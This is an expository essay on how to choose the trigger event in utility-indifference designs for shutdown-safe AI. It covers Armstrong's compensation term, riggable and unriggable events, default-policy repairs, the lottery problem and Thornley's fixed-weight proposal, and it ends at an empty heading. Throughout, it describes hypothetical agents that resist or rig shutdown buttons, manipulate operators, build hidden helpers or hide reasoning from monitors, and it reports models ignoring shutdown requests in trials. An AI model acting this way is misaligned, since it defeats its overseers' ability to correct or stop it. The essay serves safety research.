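# Choosing the Trigger Event in Indifference Designs for AI

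## How an indifference design works and where the trigger event enters

An indifference design changes an AI's goal so that the AI gains nothing by making a chosen event more or less likely. Whether this event, called the trigger event, occurs determines which goal or reward applies. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, first formalized the idea mathematically in *Utility indifference* (2010). He wanted to stop an AI from interfering with the means of shutting it down. Armstrong and others later adapted the idea to question-answering systems and to AIs that should have few side effects.

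### The off-button problem

The problem starts with an agent that maximises expected utility. A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. A factory robot's utility function might give 100 to a day of uninterrupted work and 0 to a day on which someone switches the robot off. Expected utility is the average of these numbers, weighted by probability. If there is a one-half chance that someone will switch the robot off, the expected utility of the day is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50. The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility.

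The robot has a reason to guard its button even though survival isn't part of its calculation. If the probability of a press is p, its expected utility is 100 × (1 − p). If it can cut p from 0.5 to 0.2 by locking the control room, its expected utility rises from 50 to 80, so it will lock the door as long as it loses less than 30 units of utility by doing so. In general, it will accept a loss of up to 100 times the drop in the probability of a press. Arbital's encyclopedia article *Utility indifference* makes the same point about an agent that produces paperclips, which resists being stopped because it would then make fewer paperclips.

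A shutdown button wired directly to the power supply is enough for a simple machine. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) point out in *Corrigibility* that a more capable machine could disable the wiring, talk the operators out of pressing the button, or build a second machine without one. They therefore consider making shutdown part of the agent's goal. The agent gets its normal utility if nobody presses the button, and a fixed reward c for shutting down if somebody does.

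The difficulty is choosing c, the utility the robot gets if the button is pressed. Suppose locking the door lowers the chance of a press from 0.5 to 0.2 but reduces the robot's utility from 100 to 90 on days when it goes on working. Leaving the door open is worth 50 + 0.5c, and locking it is worth 0.8 × 90 + 0.2c, so the robot locks the door whenever c is below about 73. If the robot can also raise the chance of a press to 0.8 by alarming the operators, with the same 10-unit loss, it will do so once c exceeds about 107. Between 73 and 107, it leaves the button alone. This safe range shrinks as the loss from interfering gets smaller, and with a loss of 1 unit it runs only from 97.3 to 100.7. The designers would then have to know almost exactly how much utility the robot expects from continuing to work, and that amount changes with every windfall and setback.

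Similar results hold for a wider class of agents. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proved three theorems suggesting that agents meeting some conditions that seem innocuous will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when they must sacrifice something to do so. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that a request to stop is itself evidence that carrying on would end badly, and that an agent that cares about human wishes may prefer obeying for its own sake. This is a fair limit on the theorems, but it assumes that the agent has acquired such a concern, and indifference designs are meant for cases where nobody can be sure of that. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, sent shutdown requests to seven current models partway through recorded tasks. The models failed to comply in 0.8 to 3.6 per cent of trials, depending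 on the kind of task, and the highest rate for one model on one kind of task was 11.7 per cent.

### Conditioning and intervening

An indifference design compares worlds where the trigger occurs with worlds where it does not, and it can do so in two ways. Suppose the robot overheats on 10 days in 100, and an operator presses the button on 9 of those 10 days and on no other days.

Conditioning means looking only at the days when the button in fact stayed up. The conditional probability of A given B is the probability of both divided by the probability of B. The button stays up on 91 days and the robot overheats on one of them, so the probability of overheating given no press is 1/91, or about 1 per cent.

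Intervening means fixing the button's position by stipulation, as if someone had jammed it in the up position on all 100 days. The robot then overheats on 10 of them, so the probability of overheating is 10 per cent. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this as do(no press). The do-operation cuts the button's links to its causes, so the robot's temperature no longer affects whether the button is pressed. An unpressed button therefore gives no information about the temperature, whereas under conditioning it is evidence that the robot is not overheating.

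Armstrong's construction and the version in *Corrigibility* both condition on the trigger event. Soares and colleagues suspected that some form of counterfactual reasoning might do better, because an agent that conditions can benefit from arranging for its button to be pressed if it has bad luck (the lottery problem).

### Armstrong's construction

The scenario in the 2010 report has a person sitting with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first sign of defection. An AI that knows this will deal with the detonator first. One could remove the motive by giving destruction the same utility as a successful defection. But that requires knowing the utility of defection, and anyone who knew it would do better to set it to minus infinity and be done. Armstrong wanted an adjustment that works on a utility function too complicated for its designers to follow. It goes like this:

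1. Take the set of all possible worlds, where a world is a complete history from start to finish. Each has a probability and a utility u.
2. Pick an event X with two outcomes, X = 1 with probability p and X = 0 with probability 1 − p. (The report's main proof has p − 1 for the second of these, a misprint.)
3. Sort the worlds in which X takes place into classes. Two worlds belong to the same class E if they have the same history up to X. Each class then splits into E1, the worlds where X = 1, and E0, the worlds where X = 0.
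4. Work out the average utility of each part, weighting its worlds by their probability. Call these averages U(E1) and U(E0). U(E1) is the utility the agent would expect if it were certain of being in E1.
5. Give the agent a new utility function v. Where X = 1, v = u − U(E1) + U(E0). Everywhere else, v = u.

The amount −U(E1) + U(E0) is the compensation term. Within a class, the term is the same for every world in E1, so adding it shifts the average over E1 by that amount. The average of v over E1 is therefore U(E1) − U(E1) + U(E0) = U(E0). The average of v over E0 is also U(E0), because utilities there are unchanged. The expected value of the whole class is p × U(E0) + (1 − p) × U(E0) = U(E0), which does not depend on p.

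The construction fails without the sorting by shared history in step 3. Armstrong first wanted to apply one correction to all the X = 1 worlds together, as he explains in the forum post *AI indifference through utility manipulation*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom found the flaw in this with an example of four equally likely worlds. In the version below, the agent receives either good or bad news before X.

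| News before X | Outcome of X | u | v with one overall correction | v with a correction for each class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Bad | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Bad | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With the single correction, both outcomes of X are worth 1 on average. But after good news, X = 0 is worth 2 and X = 1 is worth only 1, so the agent prefers X = 0. Correcting separately for each class of worlds that share a history up to X makes both outcomes worth 2 after good news and 0 after bad news. No observation before X can distinguish worlds in the same class, so the agent stays indifferent until X happens.

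In the robot example, X is the button press. The unpressed branch is worth 100 and the pressed branch 0, so the compensation term is 100 and both branches come to 100. Expected utility is therefore 100 at every value of p. Locking the door would lower both branches by 10 units, to 90, because the compensation makes the pressed branch match the unpressed one. The robot therefore leaves the door open, and would do so even if locking it reduced utility by only one unit.

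Compensation also does not worsen the robot's behaviour after a press. Suppose an orderly shutdown is worth 5 and a sudden halt 0. The compensation term is then 100 − 5 = 95, which brings the total to 100 for an orderly shutdown and 95 for a sudden halt, so the robot still shuts down in the orderly way. Soares and colleagues prove this in general for their version of the term.

They also prove that the robot will not make even a trivial effort to ensure that its shutdown goes well. Suppose it is writing control software for heavy machinery, and leaving out the code that halts the machinery when the button is pressed saves 1 unit of effort. A press would then be a disaster, worth −1,000. But the compensation term rises to 101 + 1,000 = 1,101, which brings the pressed branch to 101, so the robot leaves the code out. Carey and Everitt list the same weakness in *Human Control* (2023), where they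 note that such agents do not prepare for a shutdown instruction and may build subagents that ignore it. The weakness comes from subtracting U(E1), so changing the trigger while keeping that subtraction does not remove it.

The guarantee is narrow because the compensation applies only to X, and the AI keeps its old incentives about everything else. In the forum post's detonator case, an AI that seizes the detonator before defecting has a 2 per cent chance of failing for reasons other than detonation, because the plan has more steps. One that ignores the detonator has a 1 per cent chance. If a takeover is worth 100 and such a failure 0, the AI compares 98 with 99, leaves the detonator alone, and almost certainly blows up. A commenter objected that the AI would still hide its intentions, because the observer might have other ways to stop it, such as calling the power plant. Armstrong agreed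 that the explosives might make little difference to the outcome.

### Events that can serve as the trigger

In the 2010 report X is "any probabilistic event", and the examples run from a quantum measurement to a coin toss to the future value of the stock market. Armstrong recommended the quantum measurement, partly because its probability stays fixed, but the proof of equal value needs only that both outcomes are possible. A later paper is just as permissive. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, represent an event by a function that gives each complete history a number between 0 and 1, the probability that the event happened in that history. Almost anything qualifies. Designers have mainly used four kinds:

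- **A button press.** A human decision stops the agent or switches it to a different goal, and the design is there to keep the agent from causing or preventing that decision.
- **An erasure.** In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Armstrong and O'Rourke reward a question-answering AI only when a random event hides its answer from everyone, so that it has nothing to gain from manipulating its readers.
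- **An activation.** Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, send the AI's start signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it, and use the world in which the signal fails as the baseline for measuring the AI's side effects.
- **A random physical event.** A quantum measurement or a rare random check stands in for a human choice that the agent might otherwise influence.

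All of these designs depend on one event that the designer has to choose, but not all of them use a compensation term. The question-answering AI gets zero utility whenever people can read its answer, and the low-impact AI is penalized for differences between the worlds with and without activation. The algebra is valid whether or not the agent can influence the event, and whether or not people behave differently once it has occurred. Choosing the trigger is therefore a separate problem from writing down the utility function, and a correct proof about X does not help solve it.

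## What it means for an agent to be unable to influence an event

If an agent could not change the probability of its trigger event, designers could reward the two outcomes differently without giving it a reason to make either one more likely. Armstrong and O'Rourke turn this idea into a definition that can be checked.

### Riggable and unriggable events

The indicator variable for an event X gives the probability, for each complete history, that X happened. Its value is between 0 and 1 when the history doesn't settle whether X happened. Suppose a robot serves a guest who looks adult, and two-thirds of such guests are adults. If nobody checks the guest's ID, the indicator for "the guest is an adult" is still 2/3 at the end of the evening.

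While a history is unfinished, one can only work out an expected value. It depends on the agent's policy, which is the rule that fixes what the agent does after each possible history. Take every complete history that could follow from the history h so far, weight each by its probability under the policy π, and average the indicators. The result, E(X | h, π), is the probability of X given h and π. The event X is unriggable if

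E(X | h, π) = E(X | h, π′)

for every history h and every pair of policies π and π′. Otherwise it is riggable. One moment at which two policies would lead to different probabilities is enough to make an event riggable. (An earlier name for "unriggable" was "unbiasable", according to the forum post *Reward function learning the value function*.)

An ordinary off button is riggable. In Thornley's model, as Thorstad sets it out, an agent that leaves its button alone faces a press with probability g. It can lower this to f by trying to prevent a press, or raise it to h by trying to press the button itself. A guest's age is unriggable because, although the robot can change its estimate by learning about the guest's age, no policy changes the estimate on average. If the robot asks the adult-looking guest for ID, its estimate goes to 1 with probability 2/3 and to 0 with probability 1/3, which averages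 to the original 2/3.

The probabilities in the definition come from a model of the world, and Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the agent's model is correct. If the model is wrong, they say, the designers must still use it for the calculations. A robot that wrongly believes it can affect the roll of a die will still waste effort trying to.

### Equal odds are not enough

Suppose an operator is equally likely to press a robot's off button or not. The robot locks the operator out, flips a fair coin, and presses the button itself on heads. The probability of a press is still one-half, but the operator can no longer affect whether the button is pressed.

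Strictly speaking, this button is riggable, because a robot that can press it after a coin flip can also press it without flipping a coin. For the event to be unriggable and still allow the swap, the coin-flipping device would have to be the robot's only means of interfering. The swap also preserves the probability of a press only while the robot knows nothing about the operator's intentions. Once the operator reaches for the button, a press is almost certain, and a coin flip would roughly halve its probability.

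The stronger property, uninfluenceability, rules out the swap altogether. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define it for learning processes, meaning procedures by which an agent finds out which reward function it is supposed to maximise. A process is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment fix the probability of each reward function, and the agent's history matters only as evidence about those facts:

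P(reward function | history) = Σ P(reward function | environment) × P(environment | history),

where the sum runs over all the environments the agent might be in. Their definition of unriggable changes a little too. It now requires the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by probability, to be the same under every policy.

Their running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as its goal. Banking pays 10 to a child with the banker's goal, and medicine pays 1 to a child with the doctor's goal. What the child can do depends on what the parents would say:

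- **The parents agree, and each answer is equally likely.** The process is uninfluenceable. Asking either parent reveals a fact that was settled beforehand.
- **Each parent's answer is an independent fair coin flip.** The process is unriggable, because the chance of "banker" is one-half whichever parent the child asks. But it is influenceable. In the world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child's goal depends on whom it asks, so no fact about that world determines the goal.
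- **The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and the child knows this.** The process is riggable, and the child picks its own goal by picking a parent.

An unriggable process can still cause harm, as a chess example shows. A coin flip decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the flip, it can use a switch that reverses the reward, so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. The probability that the agent is rewarded for a white victory, rather than a black one, is one-half with or without the switch, so the process is unriggable. But the switch changes which coin outcome each reward function is paired with. Because losing on purpose is much easier than winning, the agent reverses the reward and then deliberately loses the game.

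*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses a definition with the same gap. Under this definition, a system influences a person's preferences if it changes the probability distribution over how those preferences develop, compared with a system that does nothing. A system that replaced the person's own changes of mind with random ones of the same frequency would not count as influencing them.

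Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse, that every unriggable process has the same expected reward function as some uninfluenceable one, given a large enough set of possible environments. In the example of the two independent parents, if both would answer "banker", the true reward is defined as 1.5 times the banker's minus 0.5 times the doctor's, and if they would disagree, it is half of each. A child who hears "banker" from the mother thinks these two cases equally likely, and their average is exactly the banker's reward. This equivalence is algebraic and offers little reassurance, since the two processes lead to the same optimal behaviour and the chess player would still lose on purpose.

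In practice the gap between being unriggable and being uninfluenceable may be narrow. According to the forum post *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, processes that are unriggable but influenceable generally become riggable if the agent can gain extra information. For example, if the child overhears that the mother favours banking, it can make banking certain by asking her or leave the probability at one-half by asking the father, so the process is now riggable.

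### The wristband robot

Armstrong and O'Rourke's example of a riggable event is set in a concert venue that sells alcohol. Half of the guests are old enough to drink, and for two-thirds of guests, appearance correctly indicates whether they are. At the door, a robot can give a guest a wristband, withhold it, or ask for ID, which is always accurate. In 1 per cent of cases, a human then checks the guest and corrects any mistake. Later the same robot works at the bar.

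The robot loses 1 unit whenever it asks for ID and 1 unit whenever the human corrects it. At the bar, it gains 1 for serving a guest with a wristband and loses 1 for serving a guest without one. Each set of rewards works well alone. With only the door rewards, the robot judges guests by their looks, because it loses 1/3 × 1/100 = 1/300 on average by giving an adult-looking guest a wristband, 2/300 by withholding it, and 1 by asking for ID. With only the bar rewards, it serves exactly the guests who have wristbands.

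The problem comes from adding the rewards from the bar and the door. Suppose that out of 600 guests, 300 look adult and 300 look too young. A robot that goes by looks makes 100 mistakes in each group, and the human catches one mistake in each group. That leaves 300 guests with wristbands, so the robot earns 300 at the bar and loses 2 at the door, an average of 298/600, or 149/300, per guest. If it gives everyone a wristband instead, the human catches 3 of the 300 minors, and the robot sells drinks to the other 597 guests. It then earns 597 − 3 = 594, or 99/100 per guest. Because this average is higher, the robot gives everyone a wristband.

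Under the definition, "the guest has a wristband" is riggable. For a guest who looks adult, the probability of this event is 299/300 if the robot hands over a wristband, 2/3 if it asks for ID, and 2/300 if it withholds one. Raising the fine for mistakes does not restore the honest policy either. With these numbers, giving everyone a wristband is best until the fine reaches 249 units, and above that the robot does better by asking for ID from everyone who looks too young.

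### Repair by a default policy

One repair replaces the event the agent can rig with a hypothetical one, namely what would have happened if the agent had followed some fixed default policy. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with an agent told to maximise whatever reward someone writes in an envelope over the next hour. That agent can write the reward itself. If it is instead told to maximise the reward that someone would have written had it never been switched on, it can still put its own note in the envelope, but it gains nothing by doing so because the note is no evidence of what would otherwise be there.

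For the robot, the default policy is to ask every guest for ID, and the new event Y is "the guest would have a wristband if the robot always asked for ID". The probability of Y takes two steps to compute:

1. For each possible starting state, work out the probability of a wristband under the default policy. It is 1 for an adult and 0 for a minor.
2. Weight these by the probability of each starting state, given everything the robot has seen.

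The probability of Y is therefore the probability that the guest is an adult, which no policy can change on average. The robot never has to carry out the default policy, under which it would lose a unit for each guest at the door.

The bar rewards now depend on Y instead of the actual wristband. Among the 300 guests who look adult, the human takes a wristband from one minor. Of the 299 who keep theirs, 200 are adults, so the robot assigns each a probability of 200/299 of being an adult. Serving them all earns 200 − 99 = 101, less 1 for the correction. Among the 300 who look too young, the human finds one adult without a wristband. The robot loses 1 for this at the door and earns 1 by serving the guest later. The honest policy therefore earns 100 units per 600 guests. If the robot also gives wristbands to the young-looking guests, there are 2 corrections in that group and no extra sales, because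 most of the group are minors and the robot will not serve them. This policy earns 98 units, 2 fewer than the honest one.

Armstrong and colleagues tested the same repair on the parents example in a 4-by-3 grid world. Money is one square north of the agent's starting position, a stethoscope is one square south, the father is one square west and the mother is two squares east. The agent loses 0.1 reward per move. The default policy is to walk to the mother, so the repaired agent treats her answer as correct. All the rewards in the table use that answer.

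| Parents' answers | Learning process | What the standard agent does | Standard agent's reward | Repaired agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Riggable | Walks to the mother, then back to the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Riggable | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent coin flips | Unriggable, influenceable | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
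| The same, but unknown | Uninfluenceable | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The second row is the strongest evidence for the repair. The standard agent can predict that either parent would say "doctor", but until it asks, its reward is half the banker's and half the doctor's. Under that mixed reward the money is worth 4.9, so the agent avoids asking. The third row is weaker evidence, because the standard agent loses there only if we assume that the mother is right when the parents disagree.

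The drawback of this repair is that the agent follows a hypothetical choice instead of the actual one. Armstrong and O'Rourke accept that it is of no use when people want the event to give them real control. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that an agent may ignore a real update to its reward function if nobody would have made that update under the default policy. This is serious for an off button, because the robot disregards exactly those presses that its own behaviour provoked. Suppose the default policy is to stand idle, and an operator presses the button because the robot has begun to flood the workshop. Nobody would have pressed the button if the robot had stood idle, so it carries on.

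The agent also still has an incentive to learn what would have happened under the default policy, and the same paper warns that it might do so by bad means, such as interrogating the user by force. An agent that is judged by a person's hypothetical preferences can also still change their actual ones. Carroll and colleagues consider an assistant that scores its actions by the preferences a person would have had without it. In their example, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, but he does nothing about it. His preferences without the assistant favour poetry, so the assistant pushes him into it, and he comes to dislike the life.

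The choice of default therefore matters a great deal. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far a system may shift a person's preferences, per step and in total, compared with a baseline policy. It acknowledges that the right baseline varies with culture and setting. In education, for example, it might be a human tutor. These limits are looser than requiring no influence at all, but they still leave the problem of choosing which hypothetical to compare against.

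### Repair by a pair of rare events

A trigger that gives people real control is hard to make unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues remark that a learning process which people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, and the reason is plain enough: people react to what the agent does. Armstrong and O'Rourke's other repair accepts a riggable event X and rewards the agent only through two unriggable events that are tied to it. (For an off button, these could be rare quantum events that press it or block it.)

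Say the agent should maximise the reward R1 if X happens and R0 if it does not. Their Definition 10 asks for unriggable events Y1 and Y0 that meet four conditions:

1. After every history, the probability of Y1 is no greater than the lowest probability of X under any policy. The probability of Y0 is likewise no greater than the lowest probability of not-X.
2. Y1 is statistically independent of R1, and Y0 of R0.
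3. After every history, the probabilities of Y1 and Y0 do not add up to zero.
4. The agent's reward is R1 multiplied by the indicator of Y1, plus R0 multiplied by the indicator of Y0.

The first condition keeps people in control. If it is certain that X has happened, the probability of not-X is 0, so the probability of Y0 must also be 0, and the agent has only R1 left to maximise. The third condition ensures that the agent always has something to maximise.

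In the concert venue, X is "the guest has no wristband". Y1 is "the human checked the guest and found no valid ID", and Y0 is "the human checked the guest and found a valid ID". The robot gets 1 for a drink if Y0 happened, -1 if Y1 happened, and 0 if the human never checked. If the robot gave out no wristbands, the human would still give them to 1 guest in 200, which is exactly the probability of Y0. If the robot gave them to everyone, the human would take them from 1 guest in 200, which is exactly the probability of Y1. The first condition therefore only just holds at the start. The third holds because a correct wristband looks the same to the robot whether or not the human has checked it.

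The second condition is less certain. Armstrong and O'Rourke argue that it holds because the drink depends only on what the robot does at the bar, and the check comes earlier. This is true of a robot that pours regardless of wristbands. But a robot that looks at wristbands first will serve every guest who has passed a check and only about half of guests overall, so serving and Y0 are correlated.

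A direct count still supports their conclusion. Out of 600 guests, the human checks 6, of whom 3 are adults. Whatever the robot did at the door, those 3 adults end up with wristbands and the 3 minors do not, so the robot earns 3 at the bar under either policy. At the door it loses 2 if it goes by looks, for a total of 1, and 3 if it gives everyone a wristband, for a total of 0. Extra wristbands no longer earn the robot anything, because they go to guests whose drinks do not count.

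At the bar, the robot goes by the actual wristband, as the designers wanted. It behaves as if a human checked every guest (effective disbelief), which has its own consequences. The repair works only if the robot can neither foresee nor affect the checks. If it learns that the human has gone home, Y0 and Y1 both have probability 0, the third condition fails, and the robot has no reason to refuse a minor a drink. If it can influence which guests are checked, Y0 and Y1 are themselves riggable.

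Rare checks also make the rewards small. Serving an adult-looking guest who has kept a wristband earns the robot 1/100 × 200/299 = 2/299 on average, or about 0.007. If the robot received a penalty of 0.01 for pouring a drink, it would serve none of these guests. The designers could multiply the bar rewards by 100, but they would need a larger factor if checks were rarer.

### Removing the motive instead of the ability

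Unriggability concerns what an agent is able to do, but an agent may be able to change an event and have nothing to gain from doing so. *MONA* (2025), a paper on training agents to judge each step by its immediate results and an overseer's approval, tests for an incentive using a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The agent has an incentive to control an event only if a path of arrows leads from its decision through the event to its reward. An ordinary reinforcement learner has such paths through all later states of the world. An agent trained by the paper's method has them only through the state its present action leads to, so it has no incentive to control a button press several steps away, even if it could cause one.

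Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, applies a similar idea to shutdown and other changes of goal. The construction goes as follows:

1. Give the agent a free option to refuse any update to its goal.
2. Score each action by the reward the agent would expect under its original goal if it took that action and refused updates.
3. Pay that score at once, whether or not the agent in fact refuses, and give it no weight on later rewards.
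4. Add a small bonus for accepting updates.

In Hudson's grid world, an agent has to cross a tile that may set off a shutdown request, and a button off the direct path disables such requests. Under the original goal, the best plan is to walk straight to the target and refuse to shut down. Under the changed goal, walking straight and accepting shutdown earns the same score plus the bonus. The detour to the button scores less because it takes longer and doesn't prevent any loss of score.

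The chance of a shutdown request no longer affects the score, as under a default policy, but a real request still takes effect, which avoids the main drawback of the default-policy repair. Hudson reports that the method produced the intended behaviour in grid worlds, and that a version written into the prompts of language models made them much less likely to disguise their reasoning from a monitor that could have them shut down. But the agent's only incentive not to block requests is the effort or resources that blocking takes. If it can disable the channel without using any, it has no reason under the score not to, so Hudson advises making the channel at least slightly difficult to disrupt.

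## Conditioning on the trigger and the lottery problem

Soares and colleagues use a human's press of an ordinary off button as the trigger and condition on it, even though an agent can manipulate whether such a button is pressed. Their agent gains nothing by changing the probability of a press, but it can gain by choosing which possible worlds contain one. This can make it treat a nearly worthless gamble as a sure win.

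### The compensated design

The model has three steps. The agent takes an action a, then observes (among other things) whether someone has pressed the button, and then takes a second action, such as carrying on or shutting down. The designers supply two utility functions, u for normal work and s for a proper shutdown. The agent maximises a combination of them, v:

- If nobody presses the button, v = u.
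- If somebody presses it, v = s + f(a), where f(a) = E[u | not pressed; a] − E[s | pressed; a].

Here E[u | not pressed; a] is the expected value of u over the worlds where the agent takes action a and nobody presses the button. As in Armstrong's construction, the compensation term f(a) replaces the value the agent expects from shutting down with the value it would expect if nobody pressed the button.

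The definition is not circular, even though the compensation f(a) depends on how the agent will behave after a press, and the agent chooses that behaviour by maximising v, which contains f(a). Since f(a) is the same for every second action, the choice depends only on s.

The value of an action then follows in five lines:

1. Split the average by whether there is a press: E[v; a] = P(not pressed; a) × E[v | not pressed; a] + P(pressed; a) × E[v | pressed; a].
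2. Without a press, v is just u, so E[v | not pressed; a] = E[u | not pressed; a].
3. With a press, E[v | pressed; a] = E[s | pressed; a] + f(a).
4. Put in the definition of f(a). The two terms in s cancel, which leaves E[v | pressed; a] = E[u | not pressed; a].
5. Both branches now have the same value and their probabilities add up to 1, so E[v; a] = E[u | not pressed; a].

The agent's objective no longer depends on the probability of a press, so the agent won't accept even the smallest loss of u to change that probability. Until it observes the button, it acts exactly like an agent that maximises u and believes that nobody will press.

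However, conditioning on the button not being pressed also changes the robot's other beliefs, such as how likely it is to overheat. Take the robot that overheats on 10 days in 100 and whose operator presses the button on 9 of those days. Suppose a normal day's work is worth 100 units, the robot does no useful work when it overheats, and a fan that costs 3 units a day would prevent overheating. A day is worth 97 units with the fan and an average of 90 without it. But the robot considers only the 91 days without a press. It works normally on 90 of those, so it values a day without the fan at about 98.9 units and chooses not to use the fan.

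### The lottery

In the fan example, the operator happens to press the button on bad days. An agent can also arrange for the button to be pressed when things go badly. Soares and colleagues describe a coin toss that is worth 10 to the agent on heads and 0 on tails. If the agent just watches, its score is 5. If it first builds a tiny arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays up only on heads, so its score is 10.

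A lottery can make the error as large as one likes. Suppose honest work earns 10, while a lottery ticket pays 1,000 with a probability of one in a million. The agent can also build a device that presses the button if the ticket loses. If the operators' own decisions have nothing to do with the ticket, the plans compare as follows:

| Plan | Real expected earnings | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 10 | 10 |
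| Ticket without the device | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Ticket with the device | 0.001 | 1,000 |

With the device in place, the button stays up only in worlds where the ticket wins, so E[u | not pressed; a] is 1,000. When the ticket loses, the compensation term raises the value of the pressed branch to 1,000, because that is what the agent would have expected with the button up. The agent therefore chooses this plan even if it knows the odds, and almost certainly ends up with a losing ticket and a pressed button. This is sometimes called an "infinite improbability drive", after the spaceship engine in Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.

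The trick needs a very reliable device. If the device fails to press after one loss in 1,000, most of the worlds without a press are worlds where the ticket lost and the device failed, and the score drops to about 1. The plan beats honest work only if the device fails less than about once in 10,000 losses. Gambles with better odds are much easier to exploit. Even a device that fails to press after half the losses raises the score of the coin toss from 5 to 6.7.

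Soares and colleagues point out more dangerous versions. If a mechanism presses the button after good news, the agent has a reason to remove that mechanism. If the operators tend to stop the agent when it gets something it values highly, the agent has a reason to change the operators. An agent that can't reach its own button may commit itself to doing damage whenever it is unlucky, so that people press the button for it. In each case, u defines what counts as good news, but the button exists because u may be wrong.

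The behaviour resembles evidential decision theory, which ranks an action by how good it would be to learn that one had taken it. The philosopher David Lewis called this "an irrational policy of managing the news". A patient who avoids a medical test because taking it would suggest illness follows much the same policy. Here, however, the problem comes from conditioning on the button, so it also affects agents that judge their actions only by what those actions cause.

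### When the agent sees the news first

The trick works only if the news can affect the button before the agent learns the news. In the three-step model, the agent learns about the coin and the button at the same moment, after its action has fixed the compensation. Soares and colleagues note that in longer runs, the compensation needs a separate value for every partial history, meaning everything the agent has done and observed so far.

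Suppose the agent sees the coin land on tails, and a slightly unreliable arm presses the button a moment later. The compensation now matches the value of carrying on after tails, which is 0. The agent therefore gains nothing from the arm, and the plan scores 5 again. Armstrong's separate correction for each class of worlds has the same effect.

An agent can get around this by building a helper that sees the news and controls the button, then lying dormant until everything is over so that it never sees the news itself. Suppose the helper receives between 1 and 10 units of wire, with each amount equally likely, and makes one paperclip from each unit, for an average of 5.5 paperclips. If the helper presses the button whenever it gets 5 units or fewer, the button stays unpressed only when it gets 6 to 10 units, so the dormant agent's score is 8, the average over those cases. If the helper presses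 the button unless it gets all 10 units, the score is 10.

### Fixing the probability of a press

Another design drops the compensation and gives each branch a fixed weight. With weights of one-half, the score of an action is

½ × E[u | not pressed; a] + ½ × E[s | pressed; a].

The agent acts as if the chance of a press were one-half no matter what it does. The advantage is that the agent now takes into account what happens after a press. The robot that could save 1 unit by leaving out the code that halts its machinery now writes that code, because leaving it out would add half a unit to the score for the unpressed branch and subtract about 500 from that for the pressed branch.

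But both halves of the score are still conditional averages, so the agent can raise its score by making the press depend on whether it wins the lottery. Suppose a press switches the agent to a different goal, and money is equally useful for both goals. Honest work scores 10. If the agent buys the lottery ticket and arranges a press only if it wins, its score is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1,000 = 500, as if it had an even chance of winning. Arranging a press only if it loses also scores 500. This is half the compensated design's score for the ticket and device, but still 500,000 times the plan's real value.

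The wire example shows the difference between the designs more clearly. Suppose the agent turns each unit of wire into one paperclip if the button stays up, or one staple if the button is pressed. It chooses its plan before it sees how much wire it has.

| Rule for pressing | Objects made on average | Score with compensation | Score with weights of one-half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
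| Press only with 10 units | 5.5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Press unless there are 10 units | 5.5 | 10 | 7.5 |

If the agent presses only when it has 10 units, the pressed worlds average 10 objects and the others 5, so the score is 7.5. The agent acts as if it would get 10 units half the time, when it gets them a tenth of the time. The rule produces no extra objects, yet the agent would give up almost 2 of its expected 5.5 units to put it in place. Preventing this requires breaking the link between luck and the press, for example with a do-operation or an added random event.

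### Thornley's proposal

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) uses the same kind of fixed weights. It proposes training agents to have no preference about when they shut down. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of time steps before shutdown. The agent should have preferences between many trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths, a condition called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). An agent has no preference between two trajectories if it chooses between them at random.

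Outside training, an agent chooses between gambles, since almost any action leaves some chance of each shutdown time. Thornley proves that POST, together with some conditions that competent agents can be expected to meet, leads to a rule called Neutrality+. Under this rule, the agent calculates its expected utility given each possible shutdown time, adds up the results without weighting them by the probability of each time, and takes the action with the highest total. Designers can choose the scale of utility for each shutdown time during training, so they can give the times any fixed weights. In effect, Neutrality+ is fixed-probability indifference with a branch for every shutdown time.

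Thornley illustrates the benefit with an agent that wants paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it has a 90 per cent chance of stopping early with 1 paperclip and a 10 per cent chance of stopping later with 3. Resisting leaves it with one fewer paperclip in either case but reverses the odds. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser resists, because resisting raises its expected number of paperclips from 1.2 to 1.8. Under Neutrality+, allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3 = 4 and resisting scores 0 + 2 = 2, so the agent allows it.

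The rule also makes the agent reckless sometimes. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn 1 dollar by working or 2 by stealing, and will earn 100 more if it is still running afterwards. The chance of early shutdown is 1 per cent if it works and 99 per cent if it steals. Working earns 100 dollars on average and stealing only 3, but under Neutrality+ working scores 1 + 101 = 102 and stealing scores 2 + 102 = 104. Thornley replies that the agent still lets people shut it down, and they can then retrain it to dislike theft.

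### Managing the news under Neutrality+

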